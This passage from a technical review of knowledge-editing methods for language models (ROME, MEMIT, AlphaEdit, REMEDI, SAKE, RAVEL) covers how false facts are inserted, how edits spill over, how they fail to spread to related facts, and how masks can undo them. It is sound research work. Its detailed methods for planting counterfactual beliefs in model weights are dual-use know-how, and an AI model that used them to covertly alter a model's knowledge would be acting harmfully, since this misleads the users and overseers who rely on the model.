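s(k) = (1·0.6 + 0·0.8) / (1·1 + 0·0) = 0.6

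Tower Bridge receives 60% of the change. If the edit adds (−1, 3) to the representation of London Bridge, it also adds (−0.6, 1.8) to that of Tower Bridge, which might be enough to make the model place Tower Bridge in Arizona too. A subject with the key (0, 1), at right angles to London Bridge's, receives none of the change.

A better estimate of C protects the keys that occur often, but it shifts the damage towards subjects that the sample text seldom mentions. If the sample text contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and Tower Bridge's key nine times, C⁻¹k\* is (0.676, −0.432). Tower Bridge's share then falls from 60% to 9%, while the share of a rarer subject with the key (0.8, −0.6) rises from 80% to 118%.

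Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for them to point in different directions. As the COUNTERFACT scores showed, a single ROME edit lowers GPT-J's score on questions about neighbouring subjects by only about four points, but those questions never mention the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the edited statement first, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". With these prompts, the unedited GPT-J ranked the Louvre's true location above the false one 62.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% after a ROME edit. The Louvre's key hadn't changed, so most of this extra damage must come from attention to the Eiffel Tower, the edited subject.

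An edit may also distort how a model represents a whole family of subjects. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, such as which entity comes two places after another. The model's representations formed rings too. A single ROME edit that replaced an answer with its immediate neighbour on the ring lowered accuracy on facts about the other rings by about 2 points. Moving the answer two places lowered it by about 67 points, and moving it three or four places lowered it by about 75. Edits that moved the answer further also distorted the rings in the model's representations more.

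A two-layer model has little capacity to store facts separately, so these losses are far larger than one should expect from a single edit to a normal model. Nishi and colleagues saw milder losses when they inserted 36 false facts about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months became, and the worse the model did on a test of general reasoning.

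### Thousands of edits at once

ROME is designed to edit one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extends it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For each fact, MEMIT searches for a vector to add to the hidden representation at the subject's last token, so it also begins with a representation edit. It then divides the change among several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the old and new representations, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

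Within each layer, the update for a whole batch of facts is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R contains the differences between their target and current values. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, and a larger C₀ protects old knowledge more. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT only makes the squared error small. This relaxation allows a single formula to handle a batch of edits.

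After 10,000 COUNTERFACT edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more likely than the original 98.9% of the time, and 88.6% of the time on reworded questions. Its score for neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50, or chance level, on all three measures, and had begun to degrade at 32 edits. MEMIT also has trouble with long sequences of edits. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to insert 2,000 facts one by one, the score for neighbouring subjects fell steadily. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

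AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), tries to rule out spill-over instead of limiting it. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, K₀, and computes a matrix P that removes from any update the part that would act on them:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-number example, protecting Tower Bridge means that the update can respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to Tower Bridge's key. London Bridge can still receive the full change, and Tower Bridge receives none. But a subject whose key is (0.8, −0.6) would receive 125% of the full change, so protecting some subjects can increase the edit's effect on a subject outside the protected sample.

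In practice the protection is also approximate, because real keys point at least slightly in almost every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the sampled keys have very little weight as free for edits. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. Its score for neighbouring subjects was 67.9, higher than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5, so the protected sample evidently doesn't cover everything the neighbouring facts depend on.

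Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same success rates at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, the rate had dropped to 48–49% in all four models. At 10,000, it was back up to 97.8% in GPT-J. More edits shouldn't repair a broken model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. Their general tests suggest real damage in Llama 3 8B, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. The edited models also produced incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether AlphaEdit or its published code was the cause.

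The method doesn't suit every architecture either. Its success rate was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra step in Gemma that rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the hidden representation. AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for this step. The method also failed on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence against it because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance.

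### Other facts about the same subject

None of these formulas prevents an edit from changing other facts about the subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ROME makes the German footballer Marco Reus a citizen of Britain, the model's answers about his wife and his other relations become British too. After another edit made Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, GPT2-XL gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona.

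Liu and colleagues call this *over-generalising* and trace it to the order in which the model processes the sentence. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the position of "Reus" can't attend to "citizen", which comes later. ROME therefore makes the MLP add the same new value there whether the rest of the prompt is about his citizenship, his wife or his club. When Liu and colleagues repeated causal tracing with noise on the words for the relation, they found almost the whole effect at the last token of the prompt rather than at the subject. Attributes that fit the relation built up at that last token until about layer 36 of 48 in GPT2-XL, well after the layer ROME edits.

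To measure the damage, Liu and colleagues added questions about unrelated facts to COUNTERFACT. *Relation Specificity* is the percentage of these questions on which the model still gives its original answer a higher probability than the inserted object. The unedited models score 100 because the questions were built from the models' own top answers. Liu and colleagues' alternative weight edit, RETS, changes a later MLP layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model has both the subject and the relation available.

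| Model | Method | New answer wins, reworded question | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT2-XL | RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

After a ROME edit, the model ranks the inserted object above the original answer on about half of the questions unrelated to that object. The problem may be worse than this suggests, because the score compares only those two answers. In the Messi example, the model would pass if it still ranked "FC Barcelona" above "Chinese", even if it named Shanghai Shenhua as his club.

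RETS shows that the position of the edit matters, but it reduces one kind of damage while causing another. Different subjects with the same relation look alike at the last token, so without an extra constraint that keeps them apart, the score for other subjects on GPT-J falls to 23.7. Even with the constraint, RETS does worse than ROME on other subjects and reworded questions, and the edited model's text is more repetitive.

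Wang and colleagues studied the same failure by examining attention heads. On their set of 1,683 facts, a ROME edit lowered GPT-J's score on questions about the subject's other relations from 79.7 to 11.9, and MEMIT lowered it to 17.4. After a ROME edit, the model gave the inserted object an average probability of 48.4% on these questions, and the correct answer 3.3%. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York might answer "New York" when asked for the tower's colour. These scores are much lower than those of Liu and colleagues, probably because the test questions differ.

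The edited value seems to attract attention that should go elsewhere. The more an edit changed the attention weights at the final position, the more probable the inserted object became, with a correlation of .62 on other relations. The largest shift in a single head towards the subject's last token predicted the errors slightly better than the total shift over all heads. Wang and colleagues then replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the unedited model. This reduced the probability of the wrongly inserted object by 54% in one test and 90% in the other, which is good evidence that the attention shift causes much of the problem.

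It also suggests penalizing such shifts in ROME's value search and in similar steps of other methods, which raised the specificity scores considerably with almost no drop in successful edits. Without the penalty, nothing steers the search away from a value that attracts too much attention, because its loss depends only on the edited fact and the phrase "is a".

### Several edits to one subject

If every fact about Marco Reus uses the same key k\*, two edits about him both set the matrix's output for that key. After the first ROME edit, Ŵk\* equals the first new value. The second edit sets the same product to another value, so the first fact survives only if the search for the second value happens to preserve it. MEMIT can insert both facts in one batch, but when their keys are identical, the average of the two target values minimizes the squared error, so each edit acts at about half strength.

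Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, confirmed that this happens. They used MEMIT to insert the same total number of facts into GPT-J, but varied whether each subject received one, two or three. The more edits each subject received, the fewer succeeded, while facts about neighbouring subjects were unaffected. The keys for two facts about one subject were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

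COUNTERFACT could not reveal this weakness because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that averages 4.9 and tested six methods on three models. ROME, MEMIT and its variant PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The first edit degraded most when the last one concerned the same subject. The other three methods were hardly affected, but they were less effective to begin with.

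### What carries over to REMEDI

REMEDI adds its vector at the same token as ROME, before the model has processed the rest of the question. The edit vector for "is located in Arizona" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask where the bridge is, who designed it or when it opened. Liu and colleagues' explanation of over-generalising should therefore apply to REMEDI too, and it fits the edit that made the model describe Euler as an opera composer and also place his birth in Italy.

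REMEDI's training does little to prevent this. Hernandez and colleagues' stability term covers the words between the subject and the answer, not questions about other relations, and the loss has no equivalent of ROME's check on "London Bridge is a". Excess attention is probably also a problem, since the edit vectors for COUNTERFACT are many times longer than the representations they change. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested REMEDI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

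The operator can avoid some of the damage by leaving the vector out when a question concerns another relation, which isn't possible with a weight edit. Choosing question by question doesn't help when the model writes a whole paragraph about the bridge, because it then uses the same edited mention for every fact.

Overlapping keys aren't a problem for REMEDI, because it doesn't change the model's weight matrices. An edit to London Bridge can affect Tower Bridge only through attention within the same text, and ten thousand edits on separate runs can't accumulate and damage the model. The operator could also add two vectors to one subject's representation without either edit overwriting the other. The two edits might still clash, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't test this, since they inserted only one attribute at a time.

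### The old fact is still there

ROME replaces the value for a subject at one layer, but this may not erase the old fact. Hochman and colleagues found that models can usually retrieve a fact through more than one set of layers, and ROME leaves most of those layers unchanged. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old fact survives the edit.

They trained a *mask*, a grid with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix, where a 1 keeps the weight and a 0 deletes it. For each model and method, they trained a single mask to work across many edits, either 3,000 single edits with ROME or a batch of 1,000 with MEMIT. The training favored masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, deleted few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original. They then applied the same mask to edits it had not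 been trained on, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Old answer beats new | Top word same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

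The two right-hand columns cover the unseen edits. For MEMIT, the mask applies to only one of the edited layers. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7% of the time.

A mask cannot store the old answers for subjects it was not trained on, so if deleting a few weights brings back the model's original answer, the information must still be in the model. The last column is the better evidence for this, because a model with no information about the subject would still rank the old answer above the new one about half the time. For a fifth to two-fifths of the edits, the original word did not come back. Those facts may be gone from the model, or the mask may not work for those edits.

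Holmov and colleagues then looked at what the mask had removed. In GPT2-XL, ROME made the edited MLP layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as in the original model, and attention in later layers carried this signal to the output. Llama 3.2 showed a weaker signal at the edited layer and a sharp rise in attention several layers later. The later MLP sublayers behaved much as they had before the edit. With the mask, the rise in attention disappeared and the old answer returned. The excess attention that Wang and colleagues treat as a side effect may be a large part of how these edits work.

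The mask also undid some of the general damage that ROME did to GPT2-XL. A ROME edit raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. After MEMIT edits, which had done less harm, the mask raised perplexity slightly.

Finally, Holmov and colleagues switched the mask on before editing to test whether ROME could succeed without the deleted weights. Its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need this shared set of weights, though evidently this is true of most edits, not all. They suggest that the owner of an open model could use such a mask to block or undo unwanted edits. They have not yet tried it on AlphaEdit.

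## Whether related facts change with the edited one

If an edit turns a cobra into a dog, the model should also say that the cobra barks. The experiment with metal olives was a poor test of such consequences, because the human data didn't show which features an olive should lose. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which the consequences are clear. It moves a subject into another category, then tests whether the model gives the subject the properties of that category.

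### From a new category to new properties

TAXI contains 164 subjects in 41 categories, each with common and rare members, such as the Labrador and the Pekingese for dogs. The categories belong to six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. Each of the 976 edits moves a subject to another category in the same group, so a cobra can become a dog but not a guitar. Powell and colleagues wrote 183 properties by hand and turned them into multiple-choice questions. The wrong options include the subject's old property and a few random ones, so guessing is right about a quarter of the time.

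*Edit success* is the share of edits after which the model ranks the new category first. *Consistency* is the share of correct answers about properties that only the new category has, such as barking. *Invariance* is the share of correct answers about properties that both categories have. The prefix prompt began "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". Under the same instruction, 19 people answered 100 questions each.

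| Llama-2 7B | Edit success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | .03 | .14 | .78 |
| Fine-tuning | .98 | .23 | .73 |
| ROME | .78 | .43 | .76 |
| Prefix prompt | 1.00 | .47 | .91 |
| People | – | .86 | .91 |

Fine-tuning almost always succeeds at the edit itself, but its consistency is no better than guessing. The test of edit success repeats the training sentence, "A cobra is a type of", so a model can pass by learning to put "dog" after those words. A question about barking doesn't contain that sentence, so the model has to connect the cobra with dogs by itself.

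The unedited model scores below chance on consistency because it tends to select the old property, which is one of the wrong options. Some of the rise from .14 to .23 after fine-tuning may therefore come from weakening the old property rather than adding the new one.

ROME's consistency of .43 is an average that includes the 22% of edits that failed. If the model scored .14 on those, as it does without an edit, the successful edits averaged about .51, slightly more than the prompt's .47. So when a ROME edit works, it may spread to other properties at least as well as a prompt does.

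Invariance is high because it tests properties that the edit should leave unchanged. Dogs and cats both have four legs, for example, so editing a Labrador into a cat should not change the answer to a question about its legs. An edit that changed nothing would score .78, and both weight edits score slightly lower. The prompt scores higher, perhaps because it names a second category from which the model can retrieve the same property.

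### From a new definition to a concept's members

TAXI changes a member's category, whereas ConceptEdit, from *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, changes the category's definition. ConceptEdit covers 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. For example, if an edit defines a publisher as a very tall building, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher.

The table shows how accurately the model predicts the words of the new definition and the net percentage of instances it stops assigning to the concept. The old and new definitions in these edits come from related concepts.

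| | Llama-2 7B Chat: definition | Llama-2 7B Chat: instances | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
| Prefix prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning again changes the edited statement and little else. When the fine-tuned Llama-2 wrote out definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old one, so the model had learned more than to predict the right words one at a time. Yet it reclassified fewer than 1% of instances as outside their concept.

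The prompt did best on TAXI but has almost no effect on instances in ConceptEdit. A TAXI prompt names the subject of the question, while a ConceptEdit prompt names only the concept, so the model can still answer from its existing association between Victoria University Press and the word "publisher". A person might also reasonably reject the definition and keep calling the press a publisher.

ROME and MEMIT change what the model retrieves at the concept's name, which also appears in the question about whether an instance belongs to the concept. This could explain why they affect more instances. But the score counts any switch from yes to no, so it can't distinguish a model that applies the new definition from one that no longer has a usable concept of a publisher.

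### Following the logic of an edit

An edited fact can logically imply others. If Jack is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Johnny's daughter. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses six kinds of test, shown here for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

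| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Two steps, through the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Two steps, through the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
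| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues drew the edits from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote rules for what each one implies. They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. A low score therefore means that an edit did not spread properly or damaged something else.

The prefix prompt, again starting with "Imagine that", beat ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. On edits to popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2 for logical generalisation with the prompt, compared with 22.0 with ROME, and 78.0 for other relations, compared with 20.6. Every method scored at least 86.8 on aliases.

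In a sample of 200 failed questions per method on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only 20.5% of ROME's failures and 11% of the prompt's. In 71% of the prompt's failures, the model wrote something like "unknown", while ROME more often led to a wrong or unrelated answer. These abstentions also help explain why the much larger GPT-3 did worse than LLaMA on logical generalisation when both used the prompt. Some of the prompt's errors may therefore reflect caution about an imaginary fact rather than an inability to reason from it.

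Related facts change less when the edited subject is famous. ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8 for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on each edit when the subject is popular. TAXI shows a much smaller difference in the same direction, where ROME's consistency was .45 for rare subjects and .40 for common ones.

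Models can also fail two-step questions because they finish the first step too late. Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that models work out the first step before starting the second in later layers, which may no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second step. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The question about Paisley Park Records never names Prince, so the model may identify him as the founder only after it has passed the layer that ROME edited. An operator using REMEDI would have no mention of Prince to edit.

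More recent weight-editing methods still don't reliably change the right related facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but so did 65% of those that should have stayed the same.

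They also found that facts were more likely to change by mistake when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Moderately similar keys helped an edit spread to facts that should change, but very similar keys could make it harder to give those facts different new answers. These are correlations, but they suggest that making an edit spread further could also increase the damage, because an edit that spreads by similarity doesn't distinguish between Prince's other siblings and his mother.

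### Supplying the consequences in advance

SAKE fits its affine map to prompts that already include the consequences of the edit, so it doesn't rely on the model to infer them. For each edit in the RippleEdits experiment, Scialanga and colleagues used 100 paraphrases, plus 10 implications for GPT2-XL or about 50 for Llama-2 7B.

The map has the form

m(h) = Ah + b

Here h is the last token's vector in the final layer. A and b give these vectors the same mean and covariance they have when added text leads the model to the new answer. If each vector were a single number, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 before the edit and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 after it, the map would be m(h) = 2h + 1.

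The matrix A lets the map move different prompts by different amounts. This helps because "The US president is" and "The son of the US president is" need different new answers. When Scialanga and colleagues instead added the same vector to every prompt, Llama-2's score on two-step questions that go through the new object fell from 44.3 to 20.8, while GPT2-XL's fell only from 50.0 to 47.9.

The following results are for Llama-2 7B on the popular subjects from RippleEdits.

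| Method | Two steps, through the new object | Two steps, through the subject | Alias | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27.5 | 8.3 | 47.7 | 29.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.8 | 9.3 | 42.4 | 24.5 |
| MEMIT, given 10 implications | 17.2 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 48.8 |
| SAKE | 44.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

SAKE does best in every column, though it still gets most two-step questions wrong. The test was harder for ordinary MEMIT than for the other methods, because it had to make all 885 edits at once. MEMIT with implications made one edit at a time and still did worse than ROME in three of the four columns. Duan and colleagues found that several weight edits to one subject interfere with each other, which may be why adding implications didn't help more.

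The table has no row for a prefix prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested one, but their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. ROME scored at least 86.8 on aliases in their tests but only about 50 in the table, so the two teams must have selected or scored the questions differently.

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with ROME and a prefix prompt on 150 COUNTERFACT facts by following the new answer with text that disputed it. When the text insisted that the answer must be something else, Llama-2 gave the new answer 92.0% of the time with SAKE, 1.3% with ROME and never with the prompt. When the text argued for the old answer, the figures were 98.7% with SAKE, 23.3% with ROME and 4.0% with the prompt.

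SAKE is robust to objections largely because it changes the last token's vector after the model has processed the objection, just before the model chooses a word. An objection, even a correct one, can therefore have little effect unless it makes the prompt so different from the examples that SAKE doesn't apply the map.

SAKE leaves the subject representation and all the earlier steps unchanged. If Llama-2 names the new president's son, SAKE's map has learned to produce that kind of answer from the supplied implications, while the rest of the model still represents the old president. Scialanga and colleagues acknowledge that SAKE also doesn't handle reversed relations.

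Weight edits can account for consequences too. Huang and colleagues' JNO method chooses the new values for an edited fact and its listed consequences together. It discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, and large changes close to facts that should stay the same. It rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce enough of the intended answers.

On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1 for logical generalisation, compared with 62.5 for SAKE and 53.8 for ROME. For other relations, the scores were 72.4, 58.7 and 36.1, in the same order. Every method in this comparison received the related facts as well as the edit, so even listing the consequences didn't make an edit spread reliably.

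### Relations that work in both directions

Even without editing, a model trained on "A is the parent of B" often can't infer that B is the child of A, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, investigated whether this failure and the poor spread of edits to related facts have a common cause.

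They trained small transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the training text included all eight relations, such as husband, daughter and brother. For the other half, it left out the father and mother relations, so the model had to infer them from the others.

All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could infer the missing parents. Those that could were all trained with strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising each fact separately, though some models trained this way still failed.

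In the successful models, the relations had a *bilinear* structure. This means that one matrix M for each relation gives a score to any pair of people:

score(s, husband, o) = sᵀMo

Here s and o are the vectors of the two people, and the score should be 1 if o is the husband of s and 0 if not. The reversed relation needs no new information, because it uses the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped:

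oᵀMᵀs = sᵀMo

If an edit changes the vector s so that Anna's husband is Carl instead of Ben, the score for Anna as Carl's wife rises by the same amount as the score for Carl as Anna's husband. Multiplying two relation matrices gives a combined relation, such as "mother's husband", so the edit can also change the father of Anna's children.

Kim and colleagues tested for this structure by fitting the matrices to some families and using them to identify relatives in others. In a model where this worked, accuracy exceeded 95% in the middle layers, compared with about 33% for guessing within the right family. The swapped and multiplied matrices also identified the right relatives. Fitting a one-way linear map or adding a fixed vector for each relation worked much less well, and none of the three methods worked well in a model with the reversal curse.

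They then made 50 edits per model, each changing one woman's husband by fine-tuning a single MLP matrix. The direct edit succeeded almost every time in both kinds of model. In the models with the bilinear structure, it usually also changed the model's answers about who the new husband's wife and the children's father were, but in those with the reversal curse it almost never did. The models where edits spread also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear test accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread.

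That figure may mostly reflect the difference between two groups of models, and a correlation doesn't prove that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. But the same editing method had very different results depending on how the model represented its facts, so the method can't be the only reason edits fail to spread.

Edits worked best in layers 1 to 4 of 12, earlier than layers 6 to 9, where the structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to be made while the representation is still forming. REMEDI also worked best in early layers on COUNTERFACT, which would fit this explanation.

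It is not known whether large pretrained models have bilinear relations. Their training text is far less orderly than a set of complete family trees, and they may represent different kinds of facts in different ways. Some evidence suggests that shared structure matters in pretrained models too. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports that an edit spreads better to a related fact when learning one fact would change the model's weights in a similar way to learning the other.

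If a model instead stores "Anna's husband is Ben" and "Ben's wife is Anna" as separate associations, editing the first would not be expected to change the second. The same limitation would apply to a REMEDI edit at "Anna", because a question about Carl's wife mentions Carl, and the operator has added nothing at his name.

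## Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

An edit can change too few related facts or too many, as when a ROME edit to a footballer's citizenship also changes his wife's. Suppose someone wants a model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The model must then represent a city's country in a way that lets an edit change it without changing the city's language.

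### Turning a read-out into an edit

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues derived edits from the way the model itself reads a fact out of a subject. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject representation at some middle layer, and o the vector at the end of the prompt from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers between them compute a complicated function, but for a given relation an affine map may come close:

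o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W is the derivative of the model's computation, or how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is the same for every subject. The constant β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the fact that W alone underestimates how much o changes from one subject to the next. Hernandez and colleagues call the map a *linear relational embedding*. Unlike REMEDI's map, it needs no training.

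To make Miles Davis a guitarist, they run the model on someone who really plays the guitar, such as Cat Stevens, and take his output vector o′. Inverting the map then gives the edit vector:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Strictly, the inversion should also divide by β, but the edits worked better without that step, which makes them larger.

An exact inverse causes trouble, as a made-up matrix with only two numbers on its diagonal, 2 and 0.1, shows. This W doubles the first number of s and shrinks the second to a tenth. Let the outputs for "guitar" and "trumpet" differ by (4, 0.5), where the 4 reflects the instrument and the 0.5 is an accidental difference between the two musicians. Then:

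Δs = (4 / 2, 0.5 / 0.1) = (2, 5)

Most of the edit goes into a direction that hardly affects the relation's output, to reproduce the accident. The unwanted 5 could also do damage elsewhere, since another relation might depend strongly on that direction. A *low-rank inverse* leaves out the small entry and gives (2, 0), which still moves the output by (4, 0).

A real W isn't diagonal, but singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength. In GPT-J, edits improved as Hernandez and colleagues kept more of the strongest directions, up to about 256 of 4,096, and got worse when they kept more than that.

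Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, including biases such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although the model could correctly name the CEOs of dozens of companies. The map failed most clearly on relations whose answers are people or companies. They suggest that the range of possible names may be too large for a linear encoding at a single layer.

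The edits worked more often than the read-outs. On average across the relations, the edits made the new object GPT-J's top prediction 81% of the time, while the map reproduced the model's own answer 59% of the time. The 81% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to make the edits succeed.

For many relations, the edit did about as well as replacing the subject's whole representation with another subject's, such as Miles Davis's with Cat Stevens's. This is an impressive test result for the map, but it doesn't show whether the edit changed only Miles Davis's instrument to guitar or also gave him Cat Stevens's other attributes. The sample texts don't show this either. After an edit that attributed Siri to Google, GPT-J wrote that it had become a huge success within Google Maps. Hernandez and colleagues didn't measure what happened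 to the subjects' other attributes.

### The true fact behind a false answer

The same maps can also show what a subject representation contains when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues' *attribute lens* applies a relation's map to a hidden representation and converts the result to vocabulary scores. With the map for capitals, for example, it shows which capital the model would be likely to decode from the vector at "England".

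The method was tested on 11,891 prompts designed to make GPT-J repeat a falsehood about something it knew. Each prompt contained a false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then the beginning of the same sentence. Another 11,891 prompts contained the false sentence once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly.

| | True answer ranked first | True answer in top three |
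|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood: GPT-J's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood: attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat: GPT-J's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat: attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

GPT-J almost never gave the true answer, but the lens could usually still recover it from the representation of the subject's last mention. So a prompt can determine the answer without replacing the fact in the subject representation. A representation edit changes that vector directly, which may partly explain why REMEDI preserved less of a subject's essence than a prefix prompt did.

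These prompts make it easy for a model to just copy the statement, though. A model might change its representation of England more if it treated the statement as information about England rather than as a sentence to repeat.

### Copying Tokyo's country into Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to test whether an edit can change one attribute of a subject without changing the others. It covers five kinds of subject: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each subject has several attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The experiments used Llama-2 7B and facts that the model nearly always got right.

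Each edit copies part of one subject's representation into another's:

h_new = h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

The projection P keeps the part of the difference that lies along certain directions and drops the rest. If those directions encode only the country, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes.

The *cause* score is the percentage of cases in which the chosen attribute takes on Tokyo's value. The *isolation* score is the percentage in which the other attributes keep the values they had for Paris. RAVEL averages the two. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 for cause and 100 for isolation, and an edit that replaces all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's scores about 100 and 0. Both average about 50, so only an average above 50 shows that the edit has separated the chosen attribute from the others.

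When the whole vector is swapped, P keeps everything, so the language and continent change along with the country. This scored an average of 40.5 on subjects held out from training. That is below 50, so the swap evidently didn't always transfer the chosen attribute either.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the directions instead. It trains P so that the swap produces Tokyo's answer for the chosen attribute. A multi-task version, MDAS, also penalises changes to the answers about other attributes. The table shows results for both methods on cities absent from training. It also includes a sparse autoencoder, which finds candidate directions without labels.

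| | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| MDAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 |

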